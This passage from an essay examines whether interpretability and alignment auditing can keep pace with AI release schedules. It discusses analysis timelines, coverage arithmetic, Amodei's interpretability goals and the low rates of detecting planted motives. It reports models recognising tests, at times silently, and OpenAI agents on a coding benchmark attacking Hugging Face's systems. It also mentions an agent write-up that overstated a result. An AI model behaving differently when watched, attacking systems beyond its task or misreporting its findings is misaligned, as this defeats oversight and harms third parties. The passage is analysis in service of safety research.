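The formula doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a model, because that decision comes before the model enters service. If the developer has w weeks between finishing a model and launching it, the analysis must take at most w weeks, however long the model will be in service (L). A two-month analysis would be too late for a four-week window. Anthropic launched its 2026 Opus models 42 to 73 days apart, so a window much longer than a few weeks would delay the next release.

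Developers can prepare tools on an early version of the model, as Anthropic does. But they also change behaviors such as refusals late in training, so they have to repeat at least part of the work on the finished model.

Faster computers shorten only the automated part of the analysis. Suppose an analysis takes six months, five for computation and one for human judgement. Making the computation ten times faster cuts the total to a month and a half. Making it a hundred times faster cuts the total to 1.05 months, still more than four weeks.

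### Can interpretability keep up?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. The aim is something like an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive. Amodei would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this goal within five to ten years, noting that researchers could now identify millions of concepts in a model and trace its steps, which nobody could do a year earlier. But Amodei also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, which would be several years before interpretability reached that goal.

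In the essay, Amodei therefore argued for speeding up interpretability research. He wanted more researchers to join the field and other companies to invest more in it. He also wanted governments to require developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, and to restrict chip exports to China so that democracies could use a lead of one or two years to make interpretability work. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

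Tools have improved a lot since then, and agents can now do some of the work. But a 12–15% success rate at detecting a planted motive is still far from reliable. The goal looks unlikely to be met on time unless progress speeds up sharply.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, gave a less confident view in September 2026, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Hubinger as writing that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up will take new techniques, such as those based on interpretability. This warning about present methods makes interpretability more important. One likely difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic reports finding signs of this with natural language autoencoders on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases in a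 test of destructive behaviour where the model never mentioned it.

Another problem with Amodei's hope of automating the search for circuits is that developers also use AI to build models. If AI sped up the analysis and the release of new models by the same factor, c/L would stay the same and coverage would not improve. If part of the analysis still needs people, coverage falls. Suppose a model serves for 12 months and its analysis takes two months, half of it automatic. The finished analysis is then available for 83% of the model's service life. If everything except the human part becomes twice as fast, the analysis takes 1.5 months and the model serves for six, so coverage drops to 75%. At four times the speed, it drops to 58%.

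Developers could avoid this by having AI do the checking too, but AI agents make mistakes that someone has to catch. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios reports that there was too much evidence for people to read, so outside investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

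*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tests whether AI evaluators can catch such mistakes by checking interpretability research, much of it done by agents, against its code and data. In one case, the write-up claimed that a circuit strongly supported the hypothesis, but the evaluator found from the results that the circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than chance. A program can catch an error like that because the number is in the files. An agent's claim about what a model intends is much harder to check, since there may be no number to compare it with.
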